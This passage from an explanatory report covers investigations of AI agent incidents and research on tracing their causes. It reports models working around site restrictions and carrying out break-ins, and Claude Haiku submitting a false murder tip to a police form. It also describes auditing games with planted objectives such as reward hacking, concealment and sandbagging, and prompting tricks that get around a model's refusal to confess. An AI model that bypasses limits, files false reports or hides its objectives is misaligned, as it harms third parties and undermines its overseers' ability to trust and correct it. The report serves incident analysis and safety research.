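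| Using link shorteners | Several models shortened web addresses | Their browsing tool limited the length of addresses |

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given.

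Four of the six examples fit that description, but some of this agreement was guaranteed because two of the four groups consist of workarounds by definition. The examples also don't show how often models met the same obstacles and stopped. Anthropic could check this for the link shorteners by finding every session in which an address was too long and counting how often the model gave up, asked for help or shortened the address. If the models nearly always gave up, persistence would be a poor description of their usual behaviour, though it might still describe these cases.

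Persistence also describes the pattern more than it explains it. A model might use a link shortener because it doesn't recognise the length limit as a restriction, or because it recognises the restriction and bypasses it to get the page. Anthropic stresses that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives, but replays with an added line saying the limit is deliberate would help distinguish these two possibilities. For the government form, investigators could rerun the task with a working practice copy. If Claude then filled in the copy and never visited the real site, the broken page would be a necessary part of the cause.

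Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its safeguards. The company also tested its new blocking tools on the cases in the report, and they stopped every one. That result is weak evidence about new kinds of behaviour, as is the rediscovery of the four known break-ins.

### A false tip about a murder

The police case doesn't fit the persistence explanation. On 18 July 2026, Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message the model sent. In it, the model claimed to remember someone matching the description near a street named on the page, and added, "Please contact me if this information is relevant."

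Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* says the model was supposed to stop before submitting, but this instruction appears to come from the separate test in which Haiku expected another screen. The difference affects the explanation because, under the instructions Anthropic quotes, the model broke no explicit rule about forms, though it should have recognised that a false witness statement could do harm.

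*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic interprets the transcript as Haiku writing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though Anthropic says this view may change. The message supports this interpretation because it asks the police to get in touch, yet Haiku left the name and contact fields blank. That makes little sense as a serious attempt to mislead detectives, and fits a model that was filling in a form for practice while obeying the ban on personal data.

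The evidence is still weak, because a careless deception could look the same. Investigators could replay the run from the moment Haiku opened the page and add a notice that detectives read every tip. If Haiku then stopped submitting, it probably hadn't understood in the original run that its message would reach anyone. They could also swap the page for a harmless form, such as a newsletter sign-up, to learn whether the form's subject affected what Haiku did.

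The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police said the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable.

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, it has a 90% chance of not reviewing the one with a particular incident. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts might not have revealed the tip either, because its published result covered only cases about as serious as the break-ins.

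### Who can inspect what

Anthropic could fully investigate the false tip because it ran the test, built the agent's tools and trained the model. In ordinary use, different companies often fill these roles. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS was the customer, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic had trained the model, and Railway held the record of the deletion. The table shows a typical arrangement for a model that its developer keeps private.

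| Record | Customer | Agent company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions to the model | Usually only the customer's own part | Yes | Yes, while it keeps the request |
| Tool results | Often incomplete | Yes | Those sent to the model |
| Reasoning text | A summary, or nothing | Whatever the developer returns | Full text |
| Model version | Often only a product name | The version it requested | The exact version |
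| Sampling settings | Rarely | Those it can set | Yes |
| Activations and training records | No | No | Yes |

A customer can read the visible transcript, compare it with its own server records and question the agent. It usually can't run a faithful replay because it doesn't have the agent company's hidden instructions. The agent company can run one by resampling from the saved request, and can edit a tool result before doing so. Where its contracts allow, it can also search other customers' transcripts for similar cases. Replit was in a particularly good position to investigate because it ran both the agent and the database.

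Only the developer can examine a private model's activations or look for a cause in its training. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed during the training of Mythos Preview that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It traced the habit to other tasks that mentioned one, went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, and changed the tasks. The developer may also know that the reasoning text is less trustworthy than it looks. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A customer could not discover this training error from a transcript.

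Developers can also compare tests with real use, which a customer with one bad transcript can't do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (broadly, reasoning about how a test works) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. For these models, test failure rates could overstate how often customers will see the same failure.

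But the developer sees only what the agent company sends to the model, which may not include what a command did to the customer's server. Anthropic may also be unable to link an outside company's requests to one another, or may already have deleted them.

Outsiders depend on what these companies choose to release. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered questions about the July break-ins, including what the task prompts were and what the models' reasoning showed. The transcript of the package upload, however, has been published.

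### Sampling settings and retired models

Even a complete transcript can give a misleading replay if the sampling settings are wrong. The most important setting is usually the temperature, *T*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at another temperature is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

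Suppose an agent is choosing between two words, and the one that begins a delete command has a 10% probability at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, that probability falls to about 1.2%. An investigator who replayed the step 100 times at the lower temperature would have about a 29% chance of seeing no deletions, and might wrongly conclude that the log was incomplete. The effect is harder to predict over a long run because the agent makes thousands of such choices.

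Replays are even harder when the model changes. If a product name always points to the newest version, a customer who replays an incident a month later may be testing a different model without knowing it. The service around a model can change too. РБК-Україна reports that Arbus mentioned an error affecting Fable 5 during its first two days, which Anthropic quickly fixed. A customer who had a bad session on one of those days couldn't reproduce the conditions after the fix.

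When a developer retires a private model, customers and agent companies can still read the transcript and search for similar ones, but they can no longer resample the model to measure how often it would have taken the action. The developer can still do this if it has kept the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and software that can run them. Anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can continue to run replays and examine its activations.

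Substituting a newer model for the original can produce the wrong answer. When Opus 5 took over Mythos 5's transcript, it never continued the package upload, so an investigator who had only Opus 5 would have learned almost nothing about why Mythos 5 went ahead. Agent companies should resample the original model soon after an incident, while it is still available, and save the results with the transcript. They may not know yet which edits will matter, but they can measure how often the unedited history leads to the same action.

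## Tests of investigators against known causes

Anthropic's September explanation of the Mythos 5 package upload fits more of the evidence than its July one, but nobody can check either against a known cause. Even two investigations that agree could be wrong in the same way. Using a method on real incidents would not reveal whether it tends to produce convincing but false explanations.

Researchers therefore build cases where the cause is already known and count how often an investigator finds it. In some cases, experts have marked the step where a task went wrong. In others, the researchers planted the cause by inserting an error into a run or training a model to have a hidden objective.

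### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs in which a team of language-model agents failed to answer a question. In 126 of the logs, software had assembled a new team for the question. These logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a ready-made team that includes a planner and a web browser, and have up to 130 steps.

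The answer key names the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Write *Z*(τ) = 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ for the run after someone corrects agent *i*'s action at step *t*. The target is then

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1,\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0 \,\}$$

*DeFA* (2026), a paper on a later method, describes a case in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. Step 16 is labelled as the cause.

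Three experts read the logs and visited websites to see what the agents could have found there. They then judged which correction would have saved the task, without running the experiment that the definition describes. This took them 84 hours in total. Each expert first labelled a third of the logs and marked the labels they were unsure of (15% to 30%, depending on the person). They discussed the unsure cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work.

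Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the answer:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

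The table averages the results with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random choice | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

Reading the whole log at once clearly helps the model name the agent. No method is much better than chance at finding the step, and this one is worse than chance on the short logs. On the long logs, the best and worst methods differ by about two logs out of 58.

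Part of the problem was the prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the long logs and added a short version of the labellers' instructions. GPT-4o's step accuracy when it read a whole log at once then rose from 6% to 24%.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. A developer deciding what to improve could use that result even though most of the individual diagnoses behind it were wrong.

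### Better scores in 2026, and a warning about planted errors

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports higher step accuracy for its method than for any of the ten approaches it was compared with. A model starts where the failure became visible and traces back through the information that led to it. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed.

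The method finds the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and the right agent in 66.7%. On the long logs, it finds the right step in 32.8% and the right agent in 74.1%. That is only two more long logs with the right step than the previous best result. When Liao and colleagues ran the method with three newer open-weight models, all three did worse than GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better investigator.

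In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a harder collection of 1,140 long failures labelled by people. In the median failure, 48 steps follow the decisive one. The best existing method they tested found the exact step in 13.2% of cases, and their own method found it in 24.1%.

Missing information explains some of the low scores. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of the logs impossible to diagnose reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and gave an investigating agent the correct answer to each task. The investigator found the right step in 30% of cases with the full record, but only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun the task raised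 its accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the right step in about seven more of the 220 cases.

Accuracy is far higher when researchers insert the error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program, with no language model, to rank steps by the words and letter sequences they contain. It found the exact step 90.9% of the time on Who&When Pro, which contains 6,257 failures with inserted errors, but only 27.1% of the time on the natural failures collected by Chen and colleagues.

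Other differences between the two sets could explain part of this gap. The planted failures average about six records and the natural ones 27 steps, and the program had nearly 30 times as many planted failures to learn from. But it still found 86.8% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words. This suggests that inserted errors leave traces in the style or form of the text, which a program can detect without any analysis of the task. When they tested the program on agent systems it hadn't seen in training, its overall accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as always choosing the last step. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose a natural failure.

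### When experts disagree about the answer

Two carefully made answer keys can differ on which step caused the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10, and another agent, whose job is to check facts, accepts it at step 12. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is step 10, because correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would choose step 12, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the checker could have caught the mistake until then. Both choices are reasonable, but an investigator who gives one will be marked wrong under the other.

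Experts who share a definition also disagree. Chen and colleagues' labellers initially had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame, for example when the planner told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist and it clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some logs had more than one problem.)

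GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. This gap may overstate how much poor labels lower the scores, because Ma and colleagues noticed the uncertainty while comparing the models' answers with the labels. A reviewer who has seen a model disagree with a label may be more inclined to doubt it.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to have a single right answer. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Some of the differences came from opposing ideas of how to do the task. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

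These figures probably overstate disagreement about the main cause, because three people could agree on the worst mistake in a log and still mark different smaller ones. In and colleagues then scored models on how closely each model's ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' combined ranking. The models did much better than chance, and the researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated them. However, a model can earn credit on this measure by listing several plausible mistakes, which is easier than identifying the one that mattered.

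The more labels are open to dispute, the more of the remaining error could come from the labels. If a fifth of them could reasonably have named another step, a perfect investigator would still match about 80%, far more than the 32.8% that Liao and colleagues achieve on the long logs. If half could, as Ma and colleagues' review suggests, a perfect investigator might match closer to 50%, and disputed labels would account for much of the remaining error.

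### Repairing the step and running the task again

An investigator can avoid relying on labels by carrying out the correction that the definition only imagines. DoVer, the method developed by Ma and colleagues, does this with failed runs from Magentic-One:

1. A model splits the log into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step and a reason.
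3. It turns this into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the planner sent to another agent.
4. The system restores the run to that point, applies the edit and continues. DoVer does this three times.

DoVer counts a proposed cause as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts the cause as refuted if fewer than two succeed and, in at least two reruns, the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress. If they followed it and came clearly closer to a solution, the cause is partly confirmed. All other results are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

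| Tasks | Causes tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Over all three sets, DoVer confirmed 49 of 234 proposed causes, refuted 46, and neither confirmed nor refuted the other 139. An investigator who only read the logs would have found all 234 equally plausible.

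A successful repair doesn't prove that the step caused the failure, and one reason is luck. DoVer compares its reruns with the original failure, not with fresh reruns of the unedited log, so it lacks the placebo that ReplayRCA uses. Ma and colleagues' own counts give a rough idea of how much this matters. All 57 of the Who&When tasks in the table had failed before, but when the researchers ran them again from the start, five succeeded with no edit at all. If every rerun had that 9% chance, two or more of three would succeed only about 2% of the time, so luck would explain few of the confirmed causes. The easier GAIA tasks are more doubtful. Magentic-One solved 19 of those 45 at the first attempt, and some of its failures were probably near misses. If such a task had a 30% chance of success on a second try, the probability of a false confirmation would be

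$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 \approx 22\%$$

That is uncomfortably close to the 35% that DoVer confirmed.

An edit can also make a task succeed without correcting the original mistake. In the film example, an instruction at step 19 to recount everything from the original table might produce the right answer, though the error was at step 16. Many of DoVer's edits similarly give the agents a new approach, and Ma and colleagues found that several different repairs could each fix the same task. If edits at three different steps all work, the reruns can't show which step caused the failure.

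Failed repairs can mislead as well. If a run contains two independent mistakes, fixing either one leaves the other in place, and DoVer could wrongly refute both explanations. In one case, DoVer correctly refuted its own proposal that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing.

In another case, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. When Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out reasonable edits.

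### Models with a planted objective

Who&When and DoVer are about finding where a task went wrong. Auditing games test whether investigators can find out what a model is disposed to do. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and people who don't know the objective try to discover it.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues). The hidden objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

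Two of the tools in that study were ways to get around the model's trained refusal to confess, since a model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it in another role. One tool had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other had it continue plain text outside the chat format.

Three successes out of four show that the task is possible, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The result also doesn't apply to every hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the target models deliberately underperformed on tests, and teams that could only send prompts and read the answers could not reliably identify these models.

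Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead and repeats each game 16 times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flatters every user, one quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. They trained each behaviour into the model in four different ways, which produced 56 models.

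The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. The table shows how often it found the planted behaviour with some of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
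| Reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These rates come from lenient scoring, since the investigator could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. A company that published ten explanations of an incident, only one of them correct, would not have explained it. All 56 models also have a hidden objective, so the rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

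The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Some had learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and others from 3,000 example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3% of games with the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. With the hardest group, no extra tool beat plain conversation by more than about two points. Continuing plain text worked best on the document-trained models, perhaps because it prompts them to produce documents like those they had learned from. If so, it would be little help in finding a motive that nobody had written down.

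Several tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features that people can label. On the model that cheats at programming, it returned features related to the input and output formats of competition problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Other tools created false leads. Models with altered activations often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued the confessions. When the investigator read the automated auditor's reports, it tested the model about a third as often. In half of those runs, it used its tests to check ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when working by itself. Someone investigating a real incident runs a similar risk if they start from a dramatic transcript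 or an agent's apology.

### How far the answer keys resemble an incident

The early Opus 4.6 incident shows how finding the step that went wrong can differ from explaining an action. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error would probably be the conflicting IP address that the model gave its target, since correcting it might have let the model finish the exercise. An investigator could get full marks for that answer without explaining why the model attacked a stranger.

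The definition doesn't apply to the agent on reports-2, because its task succeeded. The dispute over the Mythos 5 upload was about the model's reasons, so a step number can't resolve it.

Auditing games come closer to this question, but their answers are unusually simple. The researchers chose each behaviour, could describe it in a sentence, and trained the model on thousands of examples or documents about it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops by itself. Nobody planted Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it may have no one-sentence explanation that a grader could mark as correct.

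The AuditBench investigator also lacks a transcript of something the model did, which an incident team starts with. It looks for a standing habit by talking to the model and has no tool for counterfactual replay. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence about the replays that Anthropic and the UK institute relied on.

A closer test would combine the two designs. Researchers could plant a disposition, such as a readiness to ignore limits when a task is failing, in some models and give others false information that makes a harmful action look permitted. They would run both kinds on long tasks until some of each took the same harmful action, then give the transcripts and replay tools to teams who didn't know which models were which. Some of the actions would be honest mistakes, so a team that always suspected a bad motive would lose points.

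Investigators can partly test their explanations on a real incident, even without a known cause, if they record their predictions before they run a replay. Anthropic did something like this when it predicted that a domain record would not stop Opus 4.7 but a notice denying access would. Two teams with rival explanations could each predict how often the model will act after an edit that neither has tried, and then run it. The result could show which explanation better predicts the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't reveal the motive.
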